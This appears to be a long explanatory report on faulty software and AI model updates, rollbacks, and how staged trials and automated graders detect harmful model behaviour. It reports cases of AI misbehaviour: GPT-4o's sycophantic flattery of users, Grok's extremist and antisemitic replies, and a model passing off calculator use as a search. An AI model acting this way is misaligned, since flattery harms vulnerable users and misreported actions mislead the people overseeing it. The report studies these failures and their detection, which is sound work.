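Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a system into overload, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Retries are a common cause. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A network fault blocks everything for a few seconds, and each user's program tries twice more before giving up, which raises the load to 2,400 requests a second. When the network recovers, the queue is so long that the service spends its time on requests whose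 senders have stopped waiting and already tried again, so the load stays at 2,400.

At 800 requests a second, this service can therefore be healthy or overloaded, and it tends to stay in whichever state it is in. Once the service is overloaded, repairing the network isn't enough to restore it. Engineers have to block the retries or cut user traffic to below a third of capacity, about 333 requests a second, until the queue has cleared. Bronson and colleagues call a system vulnerable when it works normally but one shock could tip it into lasting overload. Efficient systems often run in this state because a company that kept traffic below 333 requests a second would be paying for capacity it rarely used.

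*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) attributes at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures.

The Microsoft outage fits the pattern only in part. As in the example, the returning servers failed under the load that the failure had created. But they still contained the July defect and needed a restart before they could do anything, so reducing the traffic alone might not have been enough. The idea is still useful for deciding what to repair. Bronson and colleagues argue that the root cause of such a failure is the loop that sustains it, not the event that set it off. By that reasoning, removing the July defect deals with one trigger, while load shedding and partitioned capacity weaken the loop for triggers nobody has thought of yet.

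### What a rollback needs

If a faulty change gets past every test, a supplier can still try to roll it back. This depends on four conditions:

- **Known cause:** engineers know which change to reverse.
- **Working previous version:** the old version still exists and is compatible with everything around it.
- **Access:** engineers can reach the affected machines.
- **Capacity:** the repaired machines can handle the traffic that returns to them.

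CrowdStrike met the first two conditions within 78 minutes but had no remote access to the crashed computers. Facebook's 2021 outage cut staff off from the systems and offices they needed to fix it. Microsoft had trouble with all four conditions, though least with access.

Finding the cause took hours because the change was so old. Engineers usually begin with whatever changed last, and monitoring systems such as Azure's Gandalf do the same. On 12 November that approach would have pointed to the Teams move or the current deployment, which had both contributed to the failure but did not contain the defect. IBTimes UK reports that diagnostic data was scattered across several systems and that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, during a response that one executive described as a "fog of war".

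Reverting to the previous version was also a problem. A day after a release, reverting undoes a single change, but after three months it also removes every other improvement and security fix made since, and newer programs may no longer work with the old version. Lamanna wrote that Microsoft's usual rollback tools and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change from several months before, so engineers built a new update that reverted only the faulty code. That presumably brought back whatever problem the July fix had solved, but a known minor problem was preferable to an outage. A supplier can prepare for this by keeping an off switch for each risky change long after the rollout ends, though old switches add clutter and need testing themselves.

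Microsoft could reach its servers because they were in its own data centres, but according to El Cronista, engineers had to take each one out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. Microsoft had automated recovery for ordinary failures, but not for one this broad.

Capacity was the hardest obstacle. A single repaired server that rejoins an overloaded pool receives far more traffic than it can handle. In the example above, with traffic at 1.2 and a limit of 1.5, at least 80 per cent of the servers must be ready before they can safely take the full load. If traffic falls to 0.5 at night, a third is enough. The update might raise the limit, but not enough for the first few servers, which would receive several times their normal load. Engineers must therefore return servers in large groups, or restrict the traffic until enough are back. iTnews reports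 that Microsoft updated large blocks at a time, in some cases more than half of a region. This conflicts with the usual advice to begin a change on a few machines, but here a few machines would have failed under the load before engineers could tell whether the repair worked.

Microsoft now wants to resolve incidents worldwide within an hour. Jason Henderson, who leads the division responsible, also wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour. According to IBTimes UK, he wrote that an urgent fix in another incident took five to six days to reach every server. Faster deployment would shorten outages like this one, but it would also spread a faulty fix worldwide within an hour, and the November outage began with a fix. Going back to code that has run for years is usually safer than releasing new code, so a company could reasonably let reversals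 move faster than other changes.

### Undoing a change and undoing its effects

A successful rollback restores the software, but it may not undo the update's effects on data or people. At Cloudflare in February 2026, stopping the faulty clean-up program did not bring back the records it had already deleted. If the new version has saved data in a format that the old one can't read, the rollback itself can cause a failure. A provider that restores an AI model's previous weights can't withdraw answers that people have already acted on.

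Email recovers unusually well because sending servers keep a message they can't deliver and retry for a limited time. El Cronista reports that Exchange Online extended its retry period from 24 to 48 hours. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, so without the extension the earliest messages would have been close to expiring. Windows Central writes that no email was lost. IBTimes UK more carefully reports that all queued business messages arrived, but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired.

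A delayed message can arrive intact but too late. IBTimes Australia reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer. The referral emails could wait in a queue for a day without damage, but the patients' care was delayed by that day. After the servers recovered, hospitals that had switched to paper records still had to enter those records into the computer.

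## Faulty updates pushed to AI models and their users

AI providers have also had to withdraw faulty updates. In some cases the service stopped, as in the cloud outages. More often the model kept answering but its answers got worse, and at first nobody could be sure anything had broken. These cases are the best evidence on whether pushing a model update is the same kind of act as pushing a software update. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one such update, which changed the weights of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used in April 2025.

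### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

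The fault came from training. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers, then improves it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

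For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change looked good when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

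| Signals in use | Score of the honest answer | Score of the flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal (80%) and one new signal (20%) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal (60%) and both new signals (20% each) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With either new signal alone, honesty still scores higher than flattery, but with both, flattery scores higher. The real changes probably didn't combine this simply, since OpenAI describes only one of the April changes as a reward signal.

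OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check. The update did well on standard sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, not with a model too eager to please ordinary ones. A small A/B test favoured the update, unsurprisingly, since it recorded what users liked. OpenAI's expert testers also talked to the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests before launch measured it.

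OpenAI launched the update on the strength of favourable numbers, despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were right, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless. If that happened often, ignoring them was easier to excuse. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

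OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, but everyone already had the update. If OpenAI had spread the release evenly over two weeks, only about a fifth of users would have had the update after three days. But fewer users would also have meant fewer complaints, so OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem.

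Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that on Tuesday OpenAI had finished the rollback for free users and was still working on it for paying subscribers.

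OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce the change in advance. Users who found ChatGPT strangely enthusiastic that weekend had little indication that the model had changed.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who mention it in posts on the social network X. Its two best-documented failures of 2025 came from its instructions, not its weights.

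At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so in reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). xAI promised further checks on employees who change the prompt, and published its prompts.

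In July, harmful instructions reached Grok by another route. xAI (2025) says it tests each new model alone and then with Grok's system prompt and tools. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company updated code that runs before a request reaches the model, and accidentally added 11 old instructions to what Grok received. xAI had tested the model with its prompt, but the old instructions changed that combination. The CrowdStrike crash had a similar cause, since the sensor code had passed its tests and failed only with a new rule.

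Most of the old instructions were harmless, such as a rule to reply in the language of the post, but xAI blamed three of them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Grok therefore produced more extremism in threads with extremist posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, some of it unprompted.

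xAI's staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. They found the three lines through ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing how the answers change. Engineers need such experiments because a line in a prompt has no fixed, documented effect. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

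Outsiders can't confirm that the old code was the whole cause. Musk had advertised an improved Grok a few days earlier. NPR reports that xAI removed a directive from the prompt on 8 July, and on 9 July Musk said the bot had been too compliant to user prompts. Publishing the system prompt only partly helps outsiders, because the harmful lines in July came from code that added text to it.

### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

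Anthropic traced the poor answers of August and September 2025 to three faults, none of them in the model's weights. One of them, a routing fault that affected Sonnet 4, sent ordinary conversations to servers set up for very long ones. Anthropic found that it misdirected at least one message for about 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code in that period. Misdirecting a small share of requests can affect many users. Someone who sends 45 requests, each with a 0.8 per cent chance of being misdirected, has a 30 per cent chance that at least one will be. In practice the harm was more concentrated, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

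A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. A few users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for choosing tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one, because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which seemed no longer necessary.

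But the workaround had also been hiding a defect in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together), this method returned completely wrong results. The error depended on unrelated details, including whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic now uses an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

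Anthropic releases changes to canary groups first and runs benchmarks. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss it. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

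The public learned of the routing fault later still, from a notice in early September, about five weeks after the fault began. The notice, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), described the fault as already fixed. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that one of the other faults had affected another model, Opus 3.

Claude Code had a new series of faults in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning and told the model to be brief. It also tried to make resuming a session after an hour's break cheaper and faster by having the program discard the older record of the model's reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program discarded that record again at every later turn. According to Anthropic, Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing. Users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

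This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated code reviewer, which found the bug when it used the newer model Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6.

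The instruction to be brief, which limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, had also passed several weeks of internal tests. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic has promised to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add bake time and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable.

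LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) objects that users spent seven weeks assuming the problem was their own. "Silence" is too strong a word for the lower default, since the program displayed a notice about it, but it fits the other two changes better. Anthropic didn't yet know the causes, but it could have said earlier and more prominently that it was investigating.

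OpenAI also had routing trouble in August 2025. GPT-5 was a network of models, some cheap and weak and others expensive and strong, and a router chose between them. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had to repair the router after the launch and brought GPT-4o back for paying users who missed it. A user whose hard question went to a weak model would have had trouble telling a routing error from a disappointing new model.

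Less is known about an August 2026 failure in which Grok gave some users gibberish, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports only that xAI called the failure a temporary bug and resolved it.

### When ChatGPT stopped answering

OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024 resembled the configuration failures at cloud companies. OpenAI runs its servers in hundreds of clusters, each with a control system that manages its machines. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), a new monitoring service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to that control system. The load grew with the size of the cluster, so a test on a smaller cluster the day before had not revealed the problem.

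The rollout to all clusters ran from 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. Pacific time. The machines needed the control system to look up each other's addresses, but they kept working at first because they stored copies of recent addresses for up to 20 minutes. Users first noticed trouble at 3:16, four minutes before the rollout ended. Engineers knew the cause by then, but they couldn't remove the monitoring service without the overloaded control system. They regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking requests and adding capacity. The last cluster recovered at 7:38.

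In June 2025 OpenAI itself received a faulty automatic update. A daily operating system update on its servers restarted a program that manages network connections. This conflicted with another program and cut many of the servers off from the network. At the worst point about 35 per cent of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI had no quick way to reconnect the servers, so engineers reinstalled the software on them, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. The company has since switched off automatic daily updates on these servers and now schedules the updates itself.

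A shortage of working servers for GPT-5.2 caused errors for about 105 minutes on 10 February 2026. While adding capacity, engineers briefly assigned some incompatible servers, which caused a second, smaller disruption, according to OpenAI (2026). A provider can't run a particular model on just any spare server.

In all three outages the model's behaviour stayed the same, and any large online service could have had a similar failure. The outages show that AI providers share the weaknesses of cloud companies, but they are poor evidence about changes to a model.

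### Tesla's driving software, October 2021

An older case involves software that ran on customers' own machines. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new release to cars in a limited trial of its driver-assistance software. The release went to 11,728 cars, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). When a car woke from a standby mode, two of its chips could lose contact with each other, which made the neural networks that process video run less consistently. The networks could then estimate other vehicles' speeds incorrectly, causing the car to give false collision warnings or brake for no reason.

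Drivers began to report this the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release for cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or both. Some cars had no automatic emergency braking for up to about a day. Tesla accepted this risk to prevent a car from braking suddenly in front of another. Engineers had found the cause by Sunday evening and began sending out a corrected release on Monday morning. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

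The trial group served as a canary release, although Tesla had presumably chosen it to test new driving features rather than to catch this fault. Tesla received only 39 reports, about one for every 300 cars, but drivers easily notice when a car brakes for no reason.

### How long each fault lasted

The times in the table are measured from the start of each release. Where a provider says only when it fixed a fault, the fault was detected no later than that.

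| Case | What changed | How the failure showed | Time to detection | Time to reversal or repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla, October 2021 | Driving software | False warnings and braking | By the next morning | Hours to switch off; about a day and a half to a fix |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Server monitoring | No service | 22 min | 4 h 47 min |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Harmful answers | About 3 days | 3 days to a prompt patch; about 5 to the rollback |
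| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Harmful answers | Not disclosed | A few hours |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Server operating system | Partial loss of service | At once | 15 h 24 min |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that adds instructions | Harmful answers | By the next morning | 16 h, by switching off |
| Claude, August 2025 | Routing | Worse answers | About 3 weeks or more | 30 days |
| Claude, August 2025 | Settings on Google's chips | Stray characters, broken code | At most 8 days | 8 days |
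| Claude, August 2025 | Token selection | Worse answers | At most 9 days | 9 days for Haiku 3.5; 17 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Default reasoning | Worse answers | Soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Handling of idle sessions | Forgetfulness | Not disclosed | 15 days |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | System prompt | Worse code | At most 4 days | 4 days |

Alarms went off within minutes when the service stopped, and most of the time went into repairs, but providers often took days or weeks to find the fault when answers got worse. A monitor that counts failed requests doesn't detect bad answers that arrive on time. Faster rollback would have shortened the two outages but done little about the routing fault at Anthropic, where the company needed a better way to measure the quality of answers.

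Harmful answers from Grok came to light faster than those from ChatGPT, probably because Grok posts its replies in public, where anyone can see and share them. ChatGPT's conversations are private, and a user who enjoys being flattered has little reason to complain.

The real delays are probably longer than those in the table, because it includes only faults that somebody found. People might never notice a change that makes answers slightly worse for one kind of question. The table also relies largely on what three AI companies have chosen to publish, so it can't show which provider makes the most mistakes.

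Only one of the 11 failures at AI companies came from new weights. The others came from prompts, routing, default settings and the software around the model. This count doesn't show that new weights are safer, since providers may change them less often and test them more thoroughly. But a provider that keeps its most careful checks for new models will miss many faults, just as CrowdStrike missed one when it tested code more carefully than content updates.

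### Are model updates pushes of the same kind?

These faulty AI updates spread in the same way as faulty software updates. Each change reached people who hadn't chosen when to receive it, and most providers had tested the change without finding the fault. Some of the causes are also familiar from software. At Anthropic, engineers exposed a latent defect when they removed a workaround, and at xAI, old instructions came back into use by accident.

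The main difference is that people can disagree about whether an update to a model is faulty, whereas a file that crashes computers is plainly faulty. The users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering GPT-4o. The lower default in Claude Code did what its designers intended, but Anthropic reversed it because users preferred better answers to quicker ones. To stop such a release in time, a provider has to decide beforehand which behaviour it would count as harm, which is much harder than listing crashes and error codes.

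This weakens the comparison with software outages but doesn't invalidate it. A staged rollout can still limit how many people receive a bad model, as long as someone can recognise bad behaviour during the early stages.

### How reversing a model differs

Hosted models are easier to restore than other software in that the developer doesn't have to diagnose the fault first. OpenAI could bring back the old GPT-4o before it fully understood what had gone wrong, because the old weights contained none of the April changes. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

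Removing one change from an AI model and keeping the others is harder. To end the Microsoft 365 outage, engineers reverted only the faulty code on the gateway servers and kept the other improvements made since. Training blends all its changes into the same billions of weights, and engineers have no reliable way to remove the effect of one reward signal. A provider can restore the old weights and lose the good changes too, or it can retrain the model, which takes longer and may introduce new faults. A system prompt is easier to edit, so OpenAI used one as a temporary patch, but this reduced the sycophancy without eliminating it.

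*OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, argues that customers of an ordinary cloud provider can often roll back a bad update or move elsewhere, whereas customers of an AI company must wait for it to act. Customers who use hosted models do have to wait, but the piece overstates the contrast. Customers of Google Cloud, Cloudflare and Exchange Online also had to wait for the supplier to repair its own systems, so control depends more on who runs the software than on whether it contains AI.

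Even a fix made centrally may reach customers at different times. Anthropic began deploying its routing fix on 4 September 2025 and finished on its own platform and Google's on 16 September, and on Amazon's on 18 September. The delay probably did little harm on Google's and Amazon's clouds, where the fault had affected far fewer requests.

When customers hold their own copies, the supplier also has to be able to reach each copy to correct it. According to Tesla, 17 cars still lacked its correction four days after the company began sending it out. The last of them had it by 12 November. Tesla could at least count these cars, because every car reports to the company.

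A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't control which version people use. It can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't delete the copies they have saved, altered or passed on. This lack of control also protects users, because a faulty new version reaches only those who decide to install it.

Restoring a model also leaves its earlier answers in place. The rollback would not have reversed a user's decision to quit a job or stop a medicine because ChatGPT had praised the idea. The old answers may also influence new ones, because an application sends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message. If a user continued a conversation from that April weekend, the restored GPT-4o would have received the earlier flattery as part of its input.

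Faulty updates to agents, which are AI systems that act through other programs, can leave more damage behind after they are fixed. Claude Code edits files and runs commands, so the poor code it wrote in March and April 2026 stayed in customers' projects after Anthropic had fixed the tool. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which partly made up for a bug that had probably used up their allowances too fast, but customers still had to find and correct the poor code themselves.

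## Whether a small trial can reveal harmful model behaviour

A bad answer doesn't trigger an alert, so a provider testing an update on a small group of users has to evaluate the answers themselves. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so providers rely on indirect signs of harm, such as ratings from users or from another model.

### What each signal misses

OpenAI uses three kinds of data in its small A/B tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

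Ratings and choices record what people think when they read an answer. They come only from people who bother to click, and they can't capture the later effects of bad advice. Usage data cover everyone, but people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they can't leave it alone. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, quotes an OpenAI spokeswoman who says that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is probably true of most returning users. But the article also describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have been a symptom of their troubles rather than the cause, but either way, a rise in usage isn't evidence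 that an update is harmless.

Complaints come from people who notice a problem and dislike it. In March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. These emails were an early sign of trouble, but they would not have appeared in a count of complaints because the users were delighted.

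Expert testers can notice a fault that nobody thought to measure. But they would have to read about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations. It's also hard to know how much weight their impressions deserve. According to OpenAI, the GPT-4o testers never named sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than its account suggests.

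An automated grader is a model instructed to look for a particular behaviour. It can read millions of conversations, but it misses anything it wasn't instructed to find. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

Even a named behaviour can be hard to recognise. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants graded the same conversations for sycophancy, escalation and six other behaviours. The correlation between their grades was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each assistant agreed more closely with a GPT-5 grader than with the other assistant, so automated graders aren't necessarily worse than people at this task.

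### A trial that favoured flattery

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the GPT-4o trial preferred the sycophantic version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

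The late-March version that OpenAI restored afterwards was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. A control group can show only whether an update is worse than the version before it. If five updates in a row each make a model slightly more flattering, the difference may look acceptable in every trial even though the total change is large. A provider also needs a fixed standard, such as a set of test conversations with a limit on the number of flattering answers. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI was still working on its own when it released the April update.

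### A doubling that the trial misses

Suppose an update doubles the rate of a serious harm from 10 to 20 per 100,000 conversations. The provider collects one million conversations with the old version and one million with the update. It has a good grader, which catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

In the control group, 100 conversations are harmful. The grader catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones, for a total of 10,089 flags. In the group with the update, 200 conversations are harmful. The grader catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 9,998 harmless ones, for a total of 10,178, so twice as many harmful conversations produce only 89 more flags.

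The real difference between the totals is 89, which is less than chance alone typically produces. The standard deviation of the difference is roughly the square root of the sum of the two counts, √(10,089 + 10,178), or about 142. The real difference is therefore about 0.6 standard deviations, far below the 1.96 needed for significance, and the trial has about a 9 per cent chance of detecting the doubling.

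The table shows what would improve those odds.

| Change to the trial | Flags, old version | Flags, update | Difference | Standard deviation | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,089 | 10,178 | 89 | 142 | 9% |
| Grader wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,090 | 1,180 | 90 | 48 | 47% |
| Grader wrongly flags 0.01% | 190 | 280 | 90 | 22 | 99% |
| People review every flag, without error | 90 | 180 | 90 | 16 | Over 99% |
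| The same, but they wrongly confirm 5% of false flags | 590 | 680 | 90 | 36 | 71% |
| 20 million conversations per group | 201,780 | 203,560 | 1,780 | 637 | 80% |

False flags are the main obstacle to detecting harmful behaviour in a small trial. A grader that caught every harmful conversation but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would add only about ten flags to the difference.

Human review works well even when reviewers make mistakes, because it removes most of the false flags. Reading all 20,267 conversations at five minutes each would take about 1,700 hours. A large company could afford that, though privacy rules may forbid the review.

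A larger trial also makes the real difference easier to detect, but the improvement is slow because that difference grows in proportion to the number of conversations, while chance variation grows with the square root of that number. ChatGPT has enough traffic for 20 million conversations per group, but smaller providers may not. A trial of that size also causes 2,000 additional harmful conversations, compared with 100 in the original trial.

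More data can't correct a grader whose error rate differs between the two versions. If longer answers from the updated model raise the rate of false flags from 1 to 1.02 per cent, the grader will add about 200 false flags per million conversations. That is more than twice the effect of the real doubling, and the same error could make a harmless update look dangerous.

### Replaying old conversations

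OpenAI has begun to test updates without exposing any users to them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, remove the last answer and have the new model write another. They then use GPT-5 graders to check the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations to check their forecasts. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

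OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts got the direction of change right for 12 of the 13 types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had previously caused trouble, got 7 right. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated software differed from the real service, a difference that engineers may be able to fix.

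The low forecast does show how precise a grader can be. If the grader flagged only 1.7 answers per 100,000, it wrongly flagged at most that many, or about one six-hundredth as many as the grader in the example above. The forecast doesn't measure how many real cases the grader missed, and a vaguer behaviour such as sycophancy is probably harder to grade this precisely.

Replaying conversations may have another advantage, because both versions can answer the same ones. Many false flags probably depend on the topic. If 90 per cent of those in the example occurred with both versions, they would cancel out, and the chance of detecting the doubling would rise from 9 to about 47 per cent.

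OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because real conversations are private. When OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead, its forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data.

### Slow harm and unusual users

Some people's crises with ChatGPT in 2025 lasted for weeks or months, so a trial of a few days would have ended too early to measure them. A test can also stop too early within a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific ideas. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5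 did so more often as the conversation went on. A grader who read only the opening turns would have rated GPT-4o higher, even though help matters more as a delusion deepens.

Replayed conversations can miss gradual escalation too. The new model writes only the last answer and the old model wrote the rest, so the test can't show where the new model would have led the user over 20 turns. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts in early experiments. To detect slower harm, a provider could keep a small random group on the old version for some months after release and compare it again with users of the new one. The provider would have to keep the old model running, and that group would go without any improvements.

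The people in a trial may also differ from other users. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers can find faults, but they probably know more about chatbots than the average user and are less likely to be in distress. Choosing users at random avoids this problem only if they use the same product as everyone else. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. Most researchers test models through the API because they can automate the tests, but most people chat in the app.

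A random trial can also include too few of the people at risk. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial group of 100,000 would contain about 70 of them. Suppose an update raises the share of these people who come to harm from 10 to 20 per cent, or from 7 people to 14, and affects nobody else. Even if the provider knew exactly whom to check, it would detect the change only about 39 per cent of the time. An average rating across all 100,000 users would not reveal the seven extra cases.

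Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. A provider can't easily identify these people, and trying to do so raises privacy problems. But the provider knows who uses the product most, so it could separately compare the heaviest users in the trial group with those in the control group.

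The earlier calculation is also too optimistic when harm is concentrated, because it treated every conversation as independent. If each affected person has ten harmful conversations, the 100 and 200 cases come from only 10 and 20 people. Even a perfect grader would then detect the doubling less than half the time.

### Right answers that become wrong

An update can also introduce ordinary mistakes. Researchers call it a negative flip when the old model answered a question correctly and the new one gets it wrong. Negative flips can be common even when the average score improves, as long as the update corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

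Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, ten times each. The average score rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and by 2.8 from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. But scores on 10.3 and 12.7 per cent of the questions, respectively, fell by more than random variation between repeated answers would explain. The new Llama did worse in physics and the new Qwen did worse in law, so a law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 for its better average would have got a model that was worse at law questions.

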